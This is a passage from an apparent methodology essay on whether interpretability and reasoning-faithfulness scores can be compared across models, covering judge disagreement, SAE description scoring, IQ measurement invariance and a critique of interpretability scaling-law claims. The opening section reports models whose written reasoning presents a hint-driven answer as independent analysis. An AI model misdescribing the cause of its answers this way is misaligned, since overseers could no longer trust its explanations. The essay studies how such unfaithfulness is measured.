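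Much of the disagreement concerns reasoning in which the model mentions the professor's suggestion, gives its own analysis, and reaches the same answer. The search patterns count this as faithful because the hint is mentioned. Young asked Sonnet to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and Sonnet often said no. Young considers both readings defensible. But the hint had changed the answer in all these cases, so a model that presents its analysis as independent misdescribes the cause. That favours the strict reading if the aim is to measure whether the model accurately explains how it reached its answer. A mention may be enough for a monitor who only needs to know that a hint was present.

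### Gaps that differ between models

The pipeline is 12.9 points more lenient overall, but the gap varies from 30.6 points higher under the pipeline to 9.1 points higher under Sonnet, so the differences between models depend on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B beats OLMo-3.1-32B by 27.0 points under the pipeline and loses to it by 12.7 under Sonnet. Switching from the pipeline to Sonnet moves Qwen from first place to seventh and OLMo from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two classifiers is 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.90. These changes contradict the claim in *Lie to Me* that the relative rankings are stable across classifiers.

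Some of the variation may come from the mix of hints that worked on each model, since the classifiers disagree far more about some hints than others, but this cannot fully explain Qwen's result. The pipeline counted only about 14 of Qwen's 1,308 cases as unfaithful, so its faithfulness rate on the professor hint was probably close to 100%, while Sonnet's was 24.2%. The gap for Qwen on this hint was therefore much larger than the average of 43.4 points.

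The length of the reasoning could also contribute. The pipeline's language models received at most 4,000 characters of it, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median length was 827 tokens for MiniMax-M2.5 and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B, so these models received all of a typical MiniMax text but only about a quarter of a typical OLMo one.

Scores also depend on which text the judge reads. A simple keyword search found the hint in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning but in none of its final answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, it found the hint in 99.3% of the reasoning and 79.9% of the final answers. A judge that saw only the answers would therefore find a much larger difference between the two models than one that saw the reasoning.

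Researchers can correct for unequal leniency if they know a judge's error rates for each model. Let h be the share of truly faithful cases that the judge counts as faithful, and f the share of unfaithful cases that it wrongly counts as faithful. Then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

Suppose a judge gives two models a rate of 70%, and h is 0.9 for both. If f is 0.1 for one model and 0.4 for the other, their true rates are 75% and 60%. Estimating h and f requires trusted labels for a sample of cases from every model. Young had no human labels, so nobody can apply this correction to the 12 models or say which classifier comes closest to the truth.

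### The missing size trend

*Lie to Me* found no strong linear relationship between the faithfulness rates from the Sonnet classifier and the logarithm of active parameters. Size accounted for 7% of the variation in the rates (R² = 0.07). The next table repeats the calculation for all three classifiers, using the published rates for the 11 models of known size.

| Classifier | R² with active parameters | R² with total parameters |
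|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Pipeline | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Sonnet | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Whether a trend appears across these models depends on the definition of size. When size is measured by total parameters, all three classifiers show larger models acknowledging hints more often. This is weak evidence that size is the cause, because there are only 11 models, the largest come from different developers than the smallest, and the largest also tend to answer more questions correctly.

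Within a family, the choice of judge can reverse the result. From OLMo-3-7B to OLMo-3.1-32B, the faithfulness rate rises by 24.1 points under Sonnet and falls by 8.3 under the pipeline. (The two models also differ in version, so size is not the only change.)

Unequal leniency can hide a trend as well as create one. If d varies between models for reasons unrelated to size, it adds noise and lowers R². If d rises or falls with size, it changes the slope. An R² of 0.07 under one judge therefore does not show that faithfulness is unrelated to size.

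### People as judges

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human judgments to compare nine image models. They studied individual units, which in most of these models are single output channels of a layer. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. The score was the share of correct choices, so guessing would give 50%.

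Zimmermann and colleagues tested about 84 randomly chosen units per model, with 30 people judging each. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images. When the example images were real photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. No model did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest, and newer designs did slightly worse. Increasing the size of the model or its training set did not improve results.

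This method avoids much of the problem with judges because participants use an explanation to answer a question instead of rating it. The unit's activations determine the right answer, so a lenient participant cannot raise a model's score. Participants for all nine models also came from the same online pool, had the same practice and attention checks, and had a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Several things could still differ between the models:

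- **Difficulty.** The two photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in a large collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply. They tried this on only two models, so the nine might not score alike on a harder version.
- **Synthetic examples.** In another condition, the examples were images generated to activate the unit. Earlier researchers had developed this technique mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each model, but could not revisit every choice.
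- **Single units.** If one model spreads a concept over many units and another stores it in one, the task will make the second look more interpretable, even if people could understand both equally well with a better method.

Human experiments are expensive, so later researchers replaced the participants with software. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) put the cost of the human study at $12,000 and had a model make the same choice between two images. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used automated measures, such as how clearly a unit's example images show its concept. Unlike Zimmermann and colleagues, it found that interpretability differs strongly between common image models, with vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional models usually scoring lower.

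The two findings may conflict because the studies used different models and measures, but the change of judge could also contribute. The automated measures rely on CLIP, a type of model that links images with text, and newer and more capable CLIP models agreed better with people. A CLIP judge might also give concepts higher clarity scores in image models that resemble it. Researchers could test this by measuring the judge's agreement with people separately for each image model.

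### Descriptions that are too broad

When language models describe neurons and SAE latents, an explainer model writes each description and a scorer model tests it. In simulation scoring, the scorer uses the description to predict the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

A good description needs both recall and precision. Recall is the share of the latent's active passages that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting passages in which the latent is active. Gao and colleagues warn that the original simulation score depends too heavily on recall. Their example is a latent active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covers every use of "stop" scores highly, even though the latent is inactive for most of them.

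This happens because the test passages, typically a mixture of the latent's most active passages and random text, rarely reveal the mistake. If "stop" appears outside the two phrases in one passage in a thousand, a test with 100 random passages has only about a 10% chance of including such a passage. The description therefore gets nearly the same score whether its precision is 10% or 2%.

Gao and colleagues say this failure gets worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. A larger dictionary might have a latent for "can't stop" alone, and the description "stop" would fit it even less well but score nearly as high. Since researchers often give larger models larger dictionaries, this bias could grow with model size.

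*FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) found a similar weakness in descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It measured purity, which is high when only passages about the described concept activate a neuron strongly. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had worse purity than the full sample.

Different tests can also give opposite results for the effect of a larger dictionary. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that latents from larger SAEs got higher scores. Puri and colleagues found the opposite for Gemma-2-2B. Between SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, purity fell from 0.69 to 0.66 and clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46. Clarity measures whether new passages that a language model writes from the description activate the latent more than ordinary text does.

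The studies used different models and judges, but their tests also differed, which may explain part of the conflict. Paulo and colleagues tested whether a description separates passages that activate a latent from passages that don't, which a broad description can often do. In the clarity test, a model writes sentences based on the description. If a latent responds to "can't stop" but is described as "stop", many of those sentences would lack the full phrase and leave the latent inactive. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists earlier studies that used recall alone, precision alone, correlation and several combined measures, so other published scores may also differ in how they treat broad descriptions.

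### Changing the explainer or the scorer

Puri and colleagues kept the latents fixed and changed the explainer. The latents came from an SAE on Gemma-2-2B.

| Explainer | Clarity | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Purity more than doubles with a stronger explainer, even though the latents are the same. Most of the gain comes from replacing the weakest explainer. Paulo and colleagues also saw gains level off. Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by Llama 3.1 70B, and both did about as well as human descriptions.

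Scores also depend on which model does the scoring. Paulo and colleagues found that a smaller scorer gives lower scores. Puri and colleagues had several models rate whether passages express a concept, then compared their ratings with GPT-4o's. On passages that GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing the concept, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with it 86% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B only 21%. On borderline passages, even GPT-4o mini agreed less than half the time. If one of the models being interpreted has more latents with borderline cases, its score will depend more on the choice of scorer.

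These results come from explainers describing fairly small models. Paulo and colleagues note that predicting when a latent is active means approximating the computation that leads up to it, which may be hard if the model is highly capable and working on a difficult task. With a fixed explainer, scores could therefore fall as models improve, even if their latents are just as orderly. Using a stronger explainer for stronger models would not make the scores comparable, because the explainer would then change along with the model. A better experiment would have several explainers describe every model. If the gap between two models shrinks as the explainer improves, part of the gap came from the explainer.

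Paulo and colleagues suggest that some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One latent, for example, made the model write words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple description. For such latents, a low score may only mean that the explanation was based on the activating text instead of the effect on the output.

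van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much scores change with the procedure, using SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text, the sample of example passages, the explainer and the wording of the description. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. They used a single scorer throughout, so any effect of the scorer would come on top of this.

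They also calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents. It is 1 if a change in procedure leaves every score the same. When they switched the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, the correlation for purity was 0.48 in Pythia and 0.29 in Apertus. For detection, in which the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the latent, it was 0.75 in Pythia and 0.85 in Apertus. The error variance may therefore differ between the two models, but the confidence intervals overlap, so these figures are not enough to establish a difference.

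Unstable scores for individual latents matter less when comparing model averages, because random errors partly cancel out. But the mean simulation score for the same Pythia SAE still ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the text, so a difference of 0.1 between two models in separate papers could come from the text alone.

### Tests that reveal their own answers

A high score may not require the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied fuzzing, a marked-token test like the one that Heap and colleagues used on random networks. In the stored tests for 500 GPT-2 Small latents, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in the wrong examples and 1.9 in the right ones. A simple rule that used the number of marks in the wrong examples and ignored the description reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the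 description.

The number of marks depends on how many tokens activate a latent, so this cue can differ between models. In a small set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, the averages were 19.9 and 9.2. A scorer that used the cue could therefore rate two models differently even if their descriptions were equally good. Chen found no sign that the language models used the cue, and removing it did not change the Llama scorer's average score. Chen concludes that the level of such a score gives little information about the description, but does not show that published rankings are wrong.

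One safeguard is to repeat the test with each description assigned to the wrong latent. On ordinary passages without the cues, one scorer's average correlation with the real activations was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Running this control on every model would show whether shuffled descriptions get the same score on each.

It would not show whether the scorer is equally accurate above the floor. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that different explainers often produce contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and that errors may go unnoticed when language models both write and grade the descriptions. They propose using agreement among three explainers and three scores as a guide to reliability, with people reviewing selected cases. They acknowledge that explainers, like test items, may agree because they share a bias.

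Human ratings are the most direct check on automated scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, and the rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. However, a correlation within one model cannot show whether the scorer rates all of that model's descriptions too high by the same amount. To detect this, researchers would need human ratings for each model, and would have to compare the average gap between human and automated scores across models as well as the correlations.

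## What non-invariance does to claims about trends

A trend claim says that interpretability rises or falls with model size, capability or time. The usual evidence is a score that rises or falls, and the factor model shows what else can move it. Let S be a small model and L a large one. Errors average out over many explanations, so the average scores are

x_S = τ_S + λ_S η_S

x_L = τ_L + λ_L η_L

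Subtracting the first from the second, then adding and subtracting λ_L η_S, gives

x_L − x_S = (τ_L − τ_S) + (λ_L − λ_S)η_S + λ_L(η_L − η_S)

The first term comes from different starting points and the second from different slopes. Only the third is a change in the construct.

Suppose the starting point rises from 0.60 to 0.75, the slope falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and the construct level is 1 in both models. The three terms are 0.15, −0.10 and 0, so the score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 although the construct level has not changed. If the level is 2 in both models, the second term becomes −0.20 and the score falls by 0.05. The same two models can therefore show a false rise for weak explanations and a false fall for strong ones. If the level instead drops from 1 in the first model to 0.5 in the second, the third term is −0.05 and the score stays at 0.80, which hides a real decline.

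The first two terms add up to the drift, which is how much the score would change if the construct stayed at the small model's level. The construct's zero point is arbitrary, and choosing a different one changes how the drift divides between the two terms but not their sum.

Measurement drift can be as regular as a real trend. If a metric's intercept and slope change linearly with the logarithm of model size, by τ₁ and λ₁ for every tenfold increase in parameters, then the average score changes by τ₁ + λ₁η per tenfold increase even when the construct stays constant at η. The averages would lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, so a close fit between score and size is not evidence that the construct changed.

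### Rising IQ scores

Psychologists faced this problem with the Flynn effect. IQ scores rose for decades, either because later generations had more of the abilities the tests measure or because the tests had become easier for people of the same ability.

Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, treated generations as groups and tested five data sets. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 to 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 to 1995, and a children's test from 1982 to 1993. The other two came from other researchers' earlier studies. Multi-group confirmatory factor analysis clearly rejected invariance between generations. Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias (a difference in intercepts).

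This result shows that the gain in total score does not measure the gain in ability, though ability may still have changed. If eight of ten subtests each rise by 2 points and the other two each rise by 12, the average gain is 4 points. If the eight are unbiased, only 2 of those points reflect ability. A researcher can still study the gain on the unbiased subtests, given a reason to trust them beyond their agreement with one another.

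Publishers also change the tests when they issue new editions. Benson, Beaujean and Taub (2015), in *Using Score Equating And Measurement Invariance To Examine The Flynn Effect*, examined the second, third and fourth editions of the Wechsler adult test. They put raw scores from the subtests the editions shared on one scale, then tested for invariance. Scores were equivalent between the third and fourth editions but not between the second and third. They found some evidence of a real increase in intelligence, but concluded that many published findings had assumed comparability without justification.

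Each step in a series of scores needs its own test for invariance, and putting the scores on a common scale does not guarantee that every step will pass. The instruments behind interpretability scores also change, since researchers keep revising their sparse autoencoders, prompts and judges. A 2024 score for one model and a 2026 score for another therefore differ in both the model and the instrument. Running the old and new versions of the instrument on the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the instrument.

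### Guide Labs' scaling laws

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (August 2026) reports that interpretability improves predictably with model size and training data in models designed to be interpretable. Guide Labs builds such models, so it has an interest in the result. Its technical report, by Madsen and colleagues, gives the methods and figures.

The models have a concept module that splits the final internal state into three parts. The first combines concepts from a fixed list of 33,732 named ones, the second combines about three times as many concepts that the model learns without labels, and the third is whatever remains. The company scored the module in four ways.

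| Score | What it measures | Better | Part of the training goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in detecting the named concepts in a passage | Lower | Yes |
| Independence loss | Overlap between the named and learned parts | Lower | Yes |
| Concept contribution | Share of the output that comes through the two concept parts | Higher | Indirectly |
| Known concept alignment | How well the words a concept promotes match its name, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model | Higher | No |

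Madsen and colleagues tested two kinds of model. Autoregressive models predict one token at a time, while causal-diffusion models fill in masked tokens in blocks. They first fitted each score m to training compute C alone, then to the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

m = e ± A × C^(−β)

m = e ± (A_P × P^(−α) + A_D × D^(−β))

Here e is the value the score approaches with unlimited resources, and the other letters except P, D and C are constants to estimate. Scores improved with compute in both kinds of model. Compute alone explained 49% to 75% of the variance (R²), and size and data together explained 62% to 94%. Concept loss and independence loss depended mostly on size, and alignment depended mostly on data.

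The higher R² is good evidence that size and data affect the scores differently. But it does not distinguish drift from a change in the construct, because a starting point that shifts smoothly with size would fit the same equations.

### What the models share

The study has unusually good candidates for anchors. Models of every size use the same list of named concepts, and the models in the size series share their training data, optimizer and learning rate. The same language model rates alignment for all of them, and it is given only a concept's name, its description and the words it promotes most. People checked a sample of the names, but this did not test whether the language model's ratings match a person's for both small and large models.

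As the models grow, their width also rises from 320 to 3,840, and the concept module's share of the parameters shrinks. A fixed list is a harder test for a narrow model, with about 105 named concepts per dimension, compared with about nine in the widest. Guide Labs suggests that larger models separate concepts better because they have more room. If so, the improvement is real for this list, but it might shrink or disappear with a list that grew in proportion to width. The larger models may also represent many more concepts than the list contains.

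Independence loss can change with width for purely arithmetical reasons. Let K and U be tables of the named and learned parts, with a row for each of n token positions, a column for each of d dimensions, and each column's average subtracted. Then

independence loss = ‖UᵀK‖² / (d² × (n − 1))

The derivation for centered kernel alignment (CKA) also applies here. Suppose every entry in K is an independent draw with variance 1. If U is unrelated to K and has the same variance, the loss is about 1 at any width. If U is an exact copy of K, the loss is about 1 + n/d, where n is the number of positions and d is the width. With 8,000 positions, that is 26 at width 320 and 3.1 at width 3,840. Complete duplication therefore looks far less serious in the wider model.

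Real activations are less evenly spread, and the effect would disappear if all the overlap lay in one direction with a fixed share of the variance. But the loss also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling both parts multiplies the loss by 16 without changing their overlap.

Concept contribution has a different weakness, because it adds up the absolute contributions of the parts. If the named part adds 5 to a token's logit, the learned part subtracts 5 and the remainder adds 1, the score is 10/11, or 91%, even though the two concept parts cancel and the whole logit equals the remainder. Madsen and colleagues note that removing the remainder from the design would raise the score to 100% by construction. They kept it because the model performed worse without it.

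The floor of the concept loss is probably the same at every size, since the list and the validation data do not change. But readers cannot tell how large an improvement is without knowing the floor. If the loss averages over all the named concepts and a passage typically contains ten of them, a model that gave every concept the same small probability, whatever the passage, would score about 0.0027. The largest diffusion model scored about 0.002. Madsen and colleagues describe a forecast within 0.0004 of the true value as close, but 0.0004 could be a large part of the distance between that value and the floor.

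Alignment is the easiest of the four scores to defend, because the names and the judge are fixed and no training goal rewards it directly. None of the four measures steering (changing the output by strengthening a concept inside the model). Madsen and colleagues tested steering on a late pretraining checkpoint of their 8-billion-parameter model. Steering expressed the target concept more strongly than prompting did (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). They attribute this to the model not having been trained with steering, and they added such training at a later stage.

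### Forecasting the largest model

Madsen and colleagues say their compute range spans three orders of magnitude. The budgets they list for the smaller concept models span a factor of 31, from 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations. Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, used about 250 times the largest of these budgets, so predicting its scores was a demanding test.

| Score | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and data | Actual |
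|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs' post says that independence loss was "better than predicted", which is true of the forecast from compute alone. But the actual loss was two and a half times as high as the forecast from size and data. That forecast had fit the smaller models better, with an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.75 for compute alone.

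Steerling-8B also differed from the smaller models in training, not just size. Its training data included synthetic text, mathematics and code, and much of its training used a different schedule for masking tokens. Its independence loss rose sharply late in pretraining, peaking at about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to the training schedules and say they did not see it in their small trial runs. In the smaller models, the final stage of training alone reduced this loss by a factor of three to ten. Differences in training can therefore change the score as much as a large difference in size.

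### What different trend claims need

A researcher who reports only that these four scores improved does not need invariance, whichever side they take on whether comparisons require it. Claims about the construct the scores are meant to measure need more support, and how much more depends on the claim.

| Claim | What it needs | Fatal failure | What researchers can correct or bound |
|---|---|---|---|
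| Direction within a family | Drift smaller than the change in score | A score that ranks explanations wrongly, or drift with no known limit | Different starting points, moderate differences in slope, noise |
| Size of a change | Known slopes | Slopes that nobody can estimate | Different starting points, a known ceiling |
| Level across families | The same construct, starting points and slopes | Different constructs | Different starting points and slopes, if the families share anchors |
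| Forecast beyond the tested sizes | Drift that stays predictable outside the tested range | A new source of drift at larger sizes | Uncertainty about the shape of the curve |

The easiest claim to support is that a construct rises or falls with model size within one family. A shared architecture and training recipe removes some sources of drift, and the claim does not require the scores to be exactly invariant. If drift is at most 0.05 in either direction and the score rises by 0.12, the construct rose, as long as better explanations get higher scores in the large model.

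Claims about the size of a gain are harder to support because the third term of the decomposition includes the slope λ_L. Even with no drift, the same rise in score can reflect a small or a large gain in the construct. Calling a model "twice as interpretable" also requires a scale with a true zero. A rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling, but if the zero were one unit lower, the same change would be a rise from 2 to 3.

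Parallel trends do not prove that score levels are comparable across families. Suppose one family scores 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 at three sizes and another scores 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Both gain 0.05 at each step, but the constant gap of 0.15 may come entirely from the metric having a different starting point in each family. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, use IQ tests of minority groups to argue against the widespread belief that equal loadings are enough to compare levels.

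Madsen and colleagues show that changing the measurement method can alter some conclusions and leave others nearly unchanged. A diffusion model's prediction loss cannot be computed exactly, so they compared four ways of estimating it on the same models. The estimated loss with unlimited resources ranged from 1.9 to 3.4, so loss levels are comparable only when the method is the same. The exponent for how fast loss falls with compute ranged from −0.071 to −0.039, so the rate of improvement also depended on the method. But the exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. Claims about how the best size grows were therefore much safer than claims about the level of loss or its rate of improvement.

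Forecasts remain uncertain however much researchers test existing models, because a source of drift may appear only at larger sizes. Researchers can at least report the forecasts from several reasonable equations. For the independence loss of Steerling-8B, the two equations gave 0.62 and 2.16, and readers who saw both figures would have had reason not to rely on either.

### Correcting for a floor

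Subtracting a null baseline removes differences in floors but not in slopes, so it can make a comparison worse. In the first example, the floors are 0.60 for the small model and 0.75 for the large one, so the corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.10. The correction turns a false rise of 0.05 into a false fall of 0.10, because the difference in floors had partly cancelled the difference in slopes.

Researchers can also correct for differences in slope if they know what a perfect explanation would score in each model. Suppose a perfect explanation has a construct level of 2, which gives scores of 1.00 and 0.95 in the two models. Dividing each corrected score by the distance from floor to ceiling gives 0.20/0.40 and 0.10/0.20, so both models score 0.5. The correction that weakened the reported trend in CKA worked this way, but few other interpretability scores have a known ceiling.

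A suitable null baseline for independence loss would shuffle the token positions in one of the two parts. This would show how much of the loss comes from the size of the activations, but it would not remove the effect of width on duplicated parts.

### Anchors and linking error

Circuits planted in models of different sizes could act as anchors, or Guide Labs' named concepts could serve as test items. Because alignment depends mainly on data, a small model trained on many tokens may have the same average alignment as a larger one trained on fewer. Researchers could pair such models and look for concepts whose ratings still differ. Like other tests for differential item functioning (DIF), this would miss a bias shared by all the concepts.

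Anchors also add uncertainty of their own. PISA, the international school assessment, repeats some questions from one round to the next so that analysts can put the rounds on a common scale. Each repeated question gives a slightly different estimate of how far the scale has shifted. In its simplest form, the linking error is the standard deviation of those shifts divided by the square root of the number of repeated questions. Analysts combine it with the sampling errors of the two rounds:

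standard error of the trend = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + linking error²)

Suppose researchers score 16 anchor circuits in a small and a large model. The scores average 0.04 higher in the large model, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the linking error is 0.08/√16, or 0.02. If other circuits average 0.10 higher in the large model, subtracting the anchors' 0.04 leaves a corrected rise of 0.06. With a standard error of 0.01 for each model's average, the 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.108. Ignoring the linking error would narrow it to 0.032 to 0.088. Testing more prompts reduces the two sampling errors, but reducing the linking error requires more anchors, or anchors whose score differences vary less.

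When six model sizes are linked one to the next, the linking errors accumulate. If the five links are independent and each has an error of 0.02, the error between the smallest and largest models is 0.02 × √5, or about 0.045. Linking each size directly to the smallest would avoid this accumulation, if the same anchors work across the whole range.

The calculation assumes that the anchors resemble the circuits of interest. Planted circuits are usually compact, and a score may shift by 0.04 for compact circuits but by 0.10 for mechanisms spread over many heads. Linking error covers uncertainty about a shift in starting point, but estimating a difference in slope would require anchors at several known levels of the construct.

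With many model families, even good anchors may not produce exactly equal intercepts. The OECD has looked for other scaling models and other ways to evaluate fit because the usual standard seemed too strict for surveys of many countries. Interpretability researchers could likewise limit how much drift is acceptable for a given claim instead of requiring none.

### Several scores and sensitivity bounds

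A trend is more convincing when it appears in scores with different biases, ideally one known to favour large models and another known to favour small ones. If both scores rise with model size, neither bias can explain the result. Scores for the faithfulness of written reasoning don't show this agreement, since some improve with size and others get worse. Adding more scores that use the same formula or the same judge does little to rule out bias.

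When researchers cannot remove a bias, they can calculate how large it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that, after subtracting a trustworthy floor, a small model scores 0.30 and a large one 0.45. Each corrected score is λη, so

η_L / η_S = (0.45 / 0.30) × (λ_S / λ_L) = 1.5 × (λ_S / λ_L)

The construct rose unless the large model's slope is at least 1.5 times the small model's. If evidence from anchors puts the ratio of slopes between 0.8 and 1.25, the construct rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.9. Researchers could report the break-even ratio of 1.5 next to the trend, so readers who expect a larger ratio can reject the conclusion.

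Bounds are only as reliable as the evidence for the limits they assume. The score for written explanations was higher for faithful explanations in a Qwen model and for unfaithful ones in a Gemma model. Its slope changed sign, so no positive ratio would cover it. Existing results can also show that a proposed limit is too narrow. Between two OLMo models, the rate of acknowledging hints rose by 24.1 percentage points under one judge and fell by 8.3 under another. If both judges measure the same construct with the same slope, their drifts differ by 32.4 points, so at least one judge's drift must be 16.2 points or more in either direction. That would rule out a limit of 10 points for both judges.
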